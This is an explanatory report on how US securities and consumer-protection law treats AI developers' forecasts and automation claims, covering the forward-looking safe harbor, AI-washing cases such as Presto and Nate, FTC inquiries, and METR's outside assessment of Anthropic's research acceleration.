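The safe harbor applies only to private suits. The SEC can bring an enforcement action over the same forecast without having to prove actual knowledge.

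### Facts inside forecasts

Companies often mix predictions with descriptions of present conditions. In 2011 and 2012, executives at Quality Systems, which sold software to medical practices, predicted rapid growth and told investors that the company's pipeline of likely sales was strong. Shareholders alleged that sales were already slowing. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit treated the growth predictions as forward-looking and the descriptions of the pipeline as statements of present fact, which the safe harbor did not protect. The court reasoned that the descriptions also weakened the protection for the predictions, because when a company supports a forecast with a false statement about the present, a warning is unlikely to be adequate unless the company admits that the statement is false.

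The safe harbor protected a vaguer statement by Tesla. In 2017 the company said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it fell far short. Shareholders argued that "on track" described the current state of its production lines, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021). The court reasoned that any announced goal implies that the company thinks it can reach it from its current position, so treating that implication as a separate fact would leave the statute with very little to protect. A statement falls outside the safe harbor only if it includes a concrete claim about present or past circumstances.

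A listed developer that says it is "on track" for an automated researcher by March 2028 would be in much the same position as Tesla. If it adds that its agents already complete 70 percent of multi-day research tasks without help, that figure is like Quality Systems' description of its pipeline, and a plaintiff could test it against the company's logs. These rulings give companies another reason to omit such figures.

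### When warnings fail

In May 2001 American Express told investors that it expected its losses on risky, high-yield corporate debt to be substantially lower for the rest of the year than in the first quarter. Two months later it announced an $826 million charge. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit found the company's warning about possible deterioration in the high-yield debt market too vague to be meaningful, partly because the company had kept using similar language after its own information changed. American Express still won because the shareholders had not adequately alleged that its executives knew the forecast was false.

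In 2007, executives at Harman International, which made car audio and navigation equipment, were optimistic about sales of portable navigation devices. Shareholders alleged that the company already held a large stock of outdated ones. Harman had issued general warnings, but the D.C. Circuit let the case proceed in 2015 because a warning isn't meaningful if it misleads investors about what has already happened. This limits how far a company can rely on the Cutera ruling. A developer that warns its automated researcher "could be delayed", when its internal schedule has already been pushed back to 2031, is describing a known delay as a possibility.

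In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the Seventh Circuit made it harder for companies to end such cases early. As Paul, Weiss explained in 2007, the court required discovery on whether a company's warnings were adequate unless the company had identified the risk that materialized. Some commentators feared that companies would stop making forecasts to avoid expensive disputes over documents, but the firm reported that the safe harbor had survived.

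The length of the warnings doesn't determine whether they are meaningful. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to investors at length but has little about risks to everyone else. In a lawsuit over one forecast, most of the filing's words about risk would be irrelevant. A useful warning about a 2028 target would explain, for example, that agents still need human help with many long tasks, or that the company may not get enough chips to run the agents' experiments.

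### Bespeaks caution

Courts protected well-hedged forecasts before Congress did. Under a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", specific warnings can make a forecast immaterial as a matter of law, because a reasonable investor who read both would not have been misled. The best-known case concerns the Trump Taj Mahal, a casino in Atlantic City. Its owners sold $675 million of bonds and said in the prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to repay the debt. They also warned that it had no operating history and might not earn enough. When the casino ran into trouble, bondholders sued. The Third Circuit ruled against them in 1993 because the warnings dealt directly with the forecast, but added that a general disclaimer would usually be inadequate.

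The bespeaks caution doctrine still matters because it applies to private companies and IPOs, which the statute leaves out, but it is narrower than the statute. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) cautions that the defenses "are not always interchangeable". Under bespeaks caution, a company with poor warnings can't fall back on the statute's actual-knowledge requirement, and courts generally don't protect a speaker who warns of a possible danger while knowing that it has already arrived. In 1996 a federal judge in New York compared such a speaker to a hiker who warns a companion about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

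IPO prospectuses can also get some protection from Rule 175, which the SEC adopted in 1979. It protects certain forecasts in SEC filings unless the company lacked a reasonable basis for them or didn't make them in good faith. In *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (October 1994), the SEC sought public comment on how companies disclosed forecasts, and Congress passed the stronger statute the following year.

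### A target date for an automated researcher

When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's 2028 goal in October 2025, the company was private, so the statutory safe harbor did not apply. An investor who bought OpenAI shares and later sued under Rule 10b-5 could try to prove recklessness. Altman also wrote at the time that OpenAI might fail completely to reach its goals. That warning was unusually frank and would help the defense under the bespeaks caution doctrine, but it left out what might cause the failure.

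According to PitchBook (2026), OpenAI filed for an IPO on June 8, a week after Anthropic. Filing alone doesn't bring a company into the safe harbor, because the company's reporting duties normally begin when its registration statement takes effect. Even then, the safe harbor's exclusion for IPOs would leave a target date in the prospectus unprotected.

Now suppose the chief executive of a listed company gives the same date on an earnings call. The date is an objective for future operations and the company files reports, so the safe harbor applies. If the executive gives the required spoken warnings and refers listeners to a document that describes the real obstacles, the company will probably win. If the warnings are boilerplate, investors still have to prove that an executive actually knew the forecast was false.

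The exact wording of a prediction could decide whether an investor can prove it false. Suppose the company's own forecasters give the project a 15 percent chance of success by March 2028. "We aim to have an automated researcher by March 2028" may still be true, because people can sincerely aim at things they will probably miss. "We expect to have one by March 2028" is false if the executive who says it accepts the 15 percent estimate. An investor who found that estimate in the company's records would have strong evidence against the second statement but much weaker evidence against the first.

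### The November 10 determination

Anthropic's statement that it has met its threshold combines several claims. The company reports a past fact (that it made a determination) and a present fact that is hard to measure (its overall rate of progress). It also makes a forecast about future models and judges that all this satisfies its policy. The *Omnicare* rules on opinions apply to that judgment.

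Anthropic could argue that the whole statement is a forecast. Under its policy, expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold, so "we have met this threshold" may mean little more than "we now expect our progress to double", which would resemble Tesla's "on track". An investor would answer that the determination was a formal decision, and that later events can't change whether the company made it. The investor has the better argument about the decision itself, though Anthropic has the better argument that the expected doubling is a forecast.

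A listed company can be liable for an insincere opinion about the present. If the same statement is classified as a forecast and carries adequate warnings, the Ninth Circuit's reading of the statute may protect the company anyway. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's determination was insincere, but the classification would determine whether a court considered its sincerity.

On November 10 the point had little practical effect, because Anthropic was not yet a reporting company and was speaking in connection with its IPO, and either fact was enough to rule out the statutory safe harbor. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, but the listing did not retroactively protect the prospectus. Dealers must generally give buyers access to the prospectus for 25 days after an IPO like this one, so an investor might argue that forecasts made during that period were still connected with the offering.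 If the company repeats the determination on an earnings call next year, the safe harbor will cover the forecast in it but not the factual parts.

| Where the company makes the forecast | Does the statutory safe harbor apply in a private suit? | Other possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or livestream before it files SEC reports | No | Bespeaks caution, opinion rules |
| IPO prospectus | No | Bespeaks caution, opinion rules, Rule 175 |
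| Earnings call after listing | Yes | Bespeaks caution, opinion rules |
| Prospectus for a later share sale | Yes, except for forecasts in the financial statements | Bespeaks caution, opinion rules, Rule 175 |

Two investors suing over the same words could therefore have to prove very different things. Suppose that Anthropic's expected doubling never comes and its shares fall. If the final registration statement still contained the determination, an investor who bought in the IPO could sue under Section 11 without proving intent, but would have to show that the determination was misleading when made. An investor who bought after hearing the forecast on an earnings call would have to show both that the warnings were inadequate and that an executive knew the forecast was false.

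Either investor would have trouble finding out what Anthropic expected. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing. Anthropic did say that it was still assessing the underlying data and evaluating what meeting the threshold implied, and it promised further reports. Those qualifications are sensible, but they don't cover what could prevent the doubling. Anthropic's warning that it might notice an acceleration too late concerns the opposite risk. A court would want to know whether Anthropic had warned elsewhere in the filing that progress could be slower than it expected.

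### The SEC's 2026 proposals

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed changes to the rules for share offerings. Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg write in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* that these could be the most significant changes in more than 20 years. The proposal would let far more companies use Form S-3, a short registration form that makes it quicker to sell additional shares. Neither their summary nor Cravath's *The Bold and the Creative (Part II)* (2026) lists any change to the statutory safe harbor.

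The proposals could still affect how soon investors buy new shares in reliance on protected forecasts. A newly public company must currently wait at least a year before using Form S-3. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework* explains that the proposals would let it use the form from the first day after its IPO. Cravath expects most companies to wait until the end of the customary 180-day period in which insiders agree not to sell. For a company that listed on November 19, 2026, that would be mid-May 2027. The safe harbor would cover forecasts in the new prospectus, but it would already cover them if the company used the longer form. Davis Polk thought the SEC might adopt final rules before the end of 2026, but the SEC had not done so by the end of October.

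A separate SEC initiative is more likely to change the law on forecasts. On May 26 the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for ideas on modernizing IPOs. The law firm Sidley Austin responded on July 30 with *IPO Modernization* (2026). It asked the SEC to permit financial projections in IPO registration statements and to protect them from Section 11's strict liability if the company had a reasonable basis for them, acted in good faith and included suitable warnings. It also asked the SEC to make the bespeaks caution doctrine a uniform rule, and supported legislation to extend the 1995 safe harbor to IPOs. The firm wrote that the safe harbor "arguably does not apply to IPOs", but the statute plainly excludes them. The SEC might not need to wait for Congress, because the statute lets it change the exclusions by rule.

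In February, Atkins had suggested another safe harbor, which would protect public companies that don't report how highly publicized events affect their businesses (Corso, 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*). It concerns omissions, so it would not extend the protection for forecasts to IPOs.

### Should the law protect forecasts nobody can test?

Sidley Austin argues that companies withhold forecasts from IPO investors because of the liability, even though managers use them to run the business. The firm advises companies and underwriters on IPOs, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the problem it describes is real. Investors in an AI developer are paying largely for what its future models will do, and they would be worse off if the company could safely discuss only last quarter's revenue.

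Judging forecasts in hindsight is also unfair to forecasters. An honest forecaster who gives events a 70 percent chance will be wrong 30 percent of the time. If every miss could lead to an expensive lawsuit, companies would either keep quiet or set targets they were almost certain to reach.

Protecting forecasts may also help safety. A company that feared being sued for declaring too early that a threshold had been met might wait until benchmarks confirmed the acceleration. By then, the models it was worried about could already be in use inside the company.

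But these arguments assume that investors can learn something from the forecast. They learn little from a target date for an "automated researcher" if the company hasn't defined the term, because it can declare success in 2028 with whatever system it has. If it admits failure, nobody can tell how badly it missed. The date may still raise the price investors will pay in the meantime.

If a company defined its milestones and gave odds for each, outsiders could check its record, which they can't do with vague targets. Suppose it gives each of ten milestones a 70 percent chance and reaches only three. If the odds were right and the outcomes independent, a result that bad or worse would happen only about 1 percent of the time. One missed milestone would be almost no evidence of overconfidence, but the full record would be good evidence of it.

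Under the 1995 statute, a company that relies on its warnings for protection must tell investors what could go wrong, but it doesn't have to define what would count as a failed prediction. Sidley Austin's proposed standard for IPO projections is stricter in one respect, because it requires a reasonable basis. A company would struggle to show a reasonable basis for predicting something it had never defined.

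## Enforcement against false AI claims

The safe harbor for forecasts doesn't apply when the government sues. Since 2024 the SEC, the Justice Department and the FTC have all brought cases over AI washing, or overstating what a company's AI does or how much the company uses it. None of the cases below is about a developer's claims to have automated its own research, but two are similar. In both, the government said that a company had reported a high rate of automation while people did the work.

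### Technology that was missing or invented

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia claimed that clients' data made its AI smarter, so that it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it had claimed between 2019 and 2023. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

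The SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act, which imposes special duties on people who give investment advice. The SEC also applied a rule that bans untrue statements of material fact in advisers' advertising. AI developers aren't investment advisers, so the SEC would have to charge them under other provisions. A judge might also have called one firm's claim to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor" puffery, but the firm settled, so no judge considered the question.

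The case against Joonko, a hiring startup, had less to do with AI than its publicity suggested. In June 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Ilit Raz, with securities fraud and wire fraud. She had raised $27 million, according to *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The SEC filed a civil suit under the antifraud laws at the same time, mostly over invented customers and revenue. The SEC's leadership at the time called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords," according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of AI cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

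Kubient, an advertising technology company, made a claim much more like a benchmark result. It told investors in its IPO that its AI product had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the company had analyzed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and received a prison sentence of a year and a day. An AI developer that published a score for a test it never ran would risk similar charges.

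In some recent cases, AI was only a way to attract money. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI trading schemes. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) describes one of the schemes, which allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn indicted officers of a company that claimed to sell AI-driven business automation, but Quinn Emanuel notes that the alleged lies were about the company's finances.

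### Presto's 95 percent

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at restaurant drive-throughs, and went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company. In investor presentations in 2022 and early 2023, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 percent at its largest customer. It also claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent and wrote in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking.

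The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled order, describes how the system worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The system then read a confirmation back to the customer. In the first version of Presto's own technology, workers entered every order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70 percent of orders.

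Presto's published rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If workers abroad had entered all 100 of 100 orders and restaurant staff had stepped in on three, Presto would have reported a rate of 97 percent, even though every order had involved a person. The units at Presto's largest customer also ran on another company's AI, which Presto had called "our technology". Presto published that supplier's rates without verifying them independently.

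In October 2022 one Presto executive advised colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that the company was telling investors about 95 percent accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began correcting its statements only after learning of the SEC's investigation. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70 percent of orders needed human help, but a month later it explained that this was the rate at a few pilot locations, and that at most of the others all orders did.

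The SEC found that Presto had violated Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids obtaining money through material misstatements, even negligent ones, in the sale of securities. The SEC also faulted the company for having no process to check its filings. As evidence that the statements were material, it cited an analyst covering the stock who had understood the rates to include any human intervention, not just intervention by restaurant staff.

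Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty. The SEC took into account the company's poor finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had made. The D&O Diary, a blog about corporate liability, cites another commentator who was "pretty sure" that this was the first AI-washing action against a company that files reports with the SEC.

### Nate's "essentially zero"

Nate was a private startup whose app was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping site. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million. In an April 2025 complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that he told investors AI completed the purchases, when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering them by hand.

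In February 2020 an employee of a venture fund asked Saniger about the app's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved." Saniger replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%" if one looked only at the automation and assumed that Nate's users were representative of the whole world. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later.

The reply was qualified and left out how often people stepped in. The investor had asked about human involvement, so the SEC argues that the reply implied most purchases needed none, though "success" by itself could mean only that the customer's order went through. According to the complaint, an employee confirmed to Saniger in June 2021 that the automation rate was "essentially zero." The rate was "effectively zero percent" according to the criminal indictment, as Fortune (2025) reported.

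The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. From the fall of 2021, the app processed a significant portion of orders automatically, but its bots worked only on sites they had been trained for. The SEC doesn't accept that this eventually made the claim true, because Saniger had promised investors something much more advanced.

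The SEC sued Saniger under Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5, seeking to make him give up his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of the management of public companies. Prosecutors charged him with one count each of securities fraud and wire fraud, and he pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first about AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement. As of mid-2026, the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for November 5. Unlike the Presto settlement, a trial would test the government's reading of an automation rate against a defendant who disputes it.

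### Hidden labor in a research lab

Presto's error would be easy to repeat in AI research. Suppose a developer reports that agents completed 80 of 100 research tasks "without human intervention", but counts only interventions by the researchers who assigned the tasks. If contractors repaired the agents' work on 60 of those 80 tasks, the agents completed only 20 without help. The developer's investors would have much the same complaint as Presto's investors, even if every entry in the developer's log was correct.

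The leading companies' published claims mostly don't hide human labor in this way. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that people review the AI's work or step in to help. An investor might still misjudge how much work people do, but could hardly claim that the company had concealed it. The risk is greater when somebody repeats a company's figure without the accompanying explanation, for example by telling investors that Claude does 80 percent of Anthropic's engineering.

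The allegations about Nate's bots also raise the question of which software counts as AI. Programmers have used tools that generate routine code for decades. Anthropic leaves some auto-generated code out when it calculates the share of code written by Claude. A developer that credited such code to its newest model would be closer to what Nate is alleged to have done, because investors would overestimate what the model can do.

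Presto and Nate were selling the automation itself, so their automation rates measured whether the product worked. An AI developer's product, however, can be excellent even if people built it. To show that a false rate of automation in development mattered to investors, the SEC would probably have to rely on what the developer had told them about the role of automation in its business.

### The FTC's demand for evidence

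The FTC requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The agency set out this rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. Under the securities laws, the SEC has to show that a statement was false or misleading, but the FTC can win by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence when it advertised, even if the claim later turns out to be true. If a company says "tests prove" a claim, it must have those tests. Otherwise, how much evidence is adequate depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would accept.

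In April 2025 the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 percent, not much better than chance. The developer of the underlying model had trained it to classify academic writing. The FTC's final order, in August 2025, required Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for future claims but included no fine.

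Claims about acceleration could have the same problem. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. An advertisement that omitted this limit would be using evidence about one kind of work to support claims about others, as the FTC said Workado had done.

In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against five targets. One was DoNotPay, which sold legal help by subscription and had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. If OpenAI sold its "research intern" under that name, the FTC could ask how the product's work compared with real interns' work. OpenAI says it took measurements, so any dispute would be about whether they were good enough.

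Staff surveys would be weak support for a claim about productivity. If Anthropic advertised that Claude makes engineers four times as productive, its March poll would show only what 130 employees believed, and METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong such beliefs can be. Quoting the employees would not necessarily help, because the FTC generally treats a testimonial in an advertisement as a claim that the product performs as described.

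The rule has limits. The FTC would have to show that a claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, and many people who buy a coding tool won't care how much AI helped to build it. A research essay isn't obviously an advertisement, either. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, although it can seek large penalties if the company later violates an order.

### The 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

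On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. The agency confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), which dates the start of the investigation to the summer. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, a source told Curi (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

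The reported topics don't include research automation, and a demand for documents isn't an accusation. But the request for marketing materials could still cover some claims about research automation. When the FTC investigated OpenAI in 2023, it asked for all advertisements and public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A request that broad would now cover the announcement that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself."

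The FTC has authority to ask about claims that an AI model helped build itself. In November 2023 it approved a ten-year resolution that makes it easier for staff to issue demands for information about products that "use or claim to be produced using artificial intelligence", a description that fits such a model almost exactly.

States can also sue over misleading AI claims. On the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

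### Small companies, large exaggerations

Most of the companies in these cases were small, and several had already collapsed. The lies the government alleged were also crude. Proving that a company had no working AI is much easier than proving that its AI sped up research by 1.4 times instead of 2. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often large developers exaggerate, or by how much.

The SEC has also charged larger technology companies. Nikola, a truck maker, paid $125 million in 2021 to settle charges that its founder had misled investors about its technology, partly with a video of a prototype rolling downhill. But that case also involved a false impression that a machine worked, not a disputed measurement.

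All of the AI cases involve overstated claims. Securities regulators usually look for investors who paid too much, and the FTC looks for customers who bought something that didn't work. A developer that understates its progress to avoid safety duties may harm neither group.

The SEC is also bringing fewer cases. It counted 348 enforcement actions, 235 of them standalone, in the fiscal year that ended in September (SEC, 2026). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) calls this a continued decline but warns companies not to mistake it for lower risk, because the agency's leaders want staff to open more cases that match their priorities. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years.

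A change in the type of case may matter more than the number of cases. The law firm Jones Day (2026) found that the SEC under the current administration appears to be focusing on intentional misconduct and moving away from negligence charges. The SEC issued the Presto order on January 14, 2025, six days before that administration took office, and its main charge required only negligence. Today the agency might not bring a case against a developer that was merely careless about an automation rate. Executives who knew a rate was false would be at greater risk, since two-thirds of the SEC's standalone cases last year named at least one individual.

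Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reported on October 30 that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures amid investors' worries about an AI bubble. The enforcement director, David Woodcock, said that the main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information", according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), which notes that no companies or filings were named in the Reuters interview. The SEC can also press companies without suing them. Donohue, a securities lawyer, writes that its staff questioned companies' descriptions of their AI through targeted comments in 2025.

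Private suits have been more common than government cases against listed companies. Cornerstone Research, which tracks securities class actions, counted seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel. Twelve of the 2025 suits came in the first half of the year, by the count mentioned earlier, so the pace seems to have slowed sharply in the second half. The totals are too small to establish a trend, and they include suits about any aspect of a company's AI business.

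### What a case about research automation would have to prove

Suppose a developer sells shares after telling investors that AI completed 80 percent of its research tasks without human help, and the SEC suspects that the true figure was 20 percent. The SEC would first have to establish what investors understood by "research tasks" and "human help", perhaps by asking analysts, as it did with Presto. It would then have to compare the claim with the developer's task logs, contractors' records and internal messages. A definition published with the number would make this much easier, unless it was so narrow that it made the claim true.

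The SEC would also have to prove that the difference was material and that the developer made the claim in connection with a sale of securities. Under Section 17(a)(2), it could win by showing that the developer should have known the claim was misleading. A case under Rule 10b-5 would require evidence of intent or recklessness, such as a message warning executives that people were doing most of the work. Prosecutors would need to prove willful fraud beyond a reasonable doubt.

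It would be much harder to prove that a claim about acceleration was false, because there is no record of how fast research would have gone without AI. If a company said AI was making its models improve twice as fast and the SEC's expert calculated 1.6 times, the company could find another expert to support its figure. The SEC would have a better case if the company had changed its method to get a higher number, or had given its own board the 1.6 figure.

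Understatement fits Section 17(a)(2) poorly, because a company that hides how fast its research is moving would normally get less money for its shares, unless investors were worried about safety or regulation. Rule 10b-5 also covers purchases, so it would fit better if a developer falsely told its employees that research had not sped up and then bought back their shares for too little. But if a developer misled only its regulators and the public, and nobody traded on what it said, the SEC would have no securities fraud to charge.

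## How outsiders can check a claim

A court can make a company open its records, but only after someone sues, and often nobody can sue over a claim that misled no investor. An outside assessor can look at the records earlier if the company agrees. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks was about double the earlier rate.

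### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on these questions for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR also studied employee surveys.

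METR did not test any unreleased models. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded. If Anthropic had run a benchmark badly, METR might have noticed from the interviews or other records, but it could not have rerun the test.

One of the most useful records was the date on which each model became available to most employees. If a company finishes two models six months apart, releases the first immediately and holds back the second for three months, the release dates will be nine months apart. Anyone relying on those dates would underestimate the rate of progress by a third.

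### From test scores to a rate of progress

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because models eventually get nearly everything right. METR therefore used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety documents, explains that the index relies on item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. In the theory's basic form, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score is

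1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once puts every model on one scale, even if some were never tested on the same benchmark. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect it to Epoch's public data, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, and an outsider can't reproduce METR's estimate from the public index.

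To detect acceleration, METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The scale also depends partly on assumptions, because capability has no natural unit. If the 19 points gained in the second period were worth only 15 on a scale that spaced the hardest tasks more closely, the ratio would fall to 1.5. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

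Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Under the formula above, a rise from 98 to 99 percent on a benchmark counts as about 18 times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 51 percent. A few mislabeled questions could therefore noticeably change the estimate for the newest models, which matter most for the slope after October 2025.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the industry-wide figure the less reliable one. An investor who read only "twice as fast" would not know that the industry-wide comparison gave a much lower number.

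METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that the rate had roughly doubled, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz notes that access to recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic safety document, to about 1.9. With released models alone, he writes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos had caused a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

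### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. METR did not measure AI's share, and even the people closest to the work disagreed about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher said staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

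This guess matters for Anthropic's automation threshold, which compares the current pace of progress with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. It would then be wrong to say that AI had doubled the pace, even though the pace had doubled. The difference between 1.7 and 2 is well within METR's uncertainty, so it can't settle whether Anthropic has met its threshold, but showing that AI doubled the pace takes different evidence from showing that the pace doubled.

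Staff gave a much higher number when asked about their own work. Voting by emoji in informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The staff figure doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate for the whole company. In the simple economic model described earlier, multiplying labor by 12 makes progress only 1.6 times as fast if labor has a weight of 0.19, the value implied by Anthropic's remark about a fortyfold uplift.

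### Who controlled the evidence

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact any information that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

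Readers can at least see what kind of evidence is missing. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and according to Bot Mutiny, the redacted items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, but readers can't examine the analysis behind that finding.

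Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions as protection against competitors but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." This reliance matters more because METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

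METR had also started to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR reached a conclusion. This did not affect the acceleration estimate, but it shows that the company being assessed could decide which questions METR answered.

METR still had better terms than in a review it had published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because an assessor who sees little confidential material gives the company little to remove.

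Anthropic had announced the deeper arrangement on October 15. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic was giving a METR team "employee-like access" because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some details could help malicious actors, the company wrote, and others were commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz suggests another option, that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then judge the evidence without giving it to competitors, if they kept it secret and had experts to interpret it.

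### Compared with a financial audit

With financial audits, too, the public has to trust someone who has seen confidential records, such as customer contracts and bank statements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for comparably rigorous scrutiny of leading AI companies. They define an audit as a third party using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of these researchers work at organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they know the obstacles well but also have an interest in the demand for such work.

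The largest difference from financial auditing is in standards. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the SEC supervises, sets auditing standards and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Accounting rules specify what counts as revenue, so two competent auditors with the same records should arrive at nearly the same figure. There is no accepted standard for measuring acceleration, so METR had to choose an index, a set of models and a date for the change in trend, and other reasonable choices would have given quite different answers.

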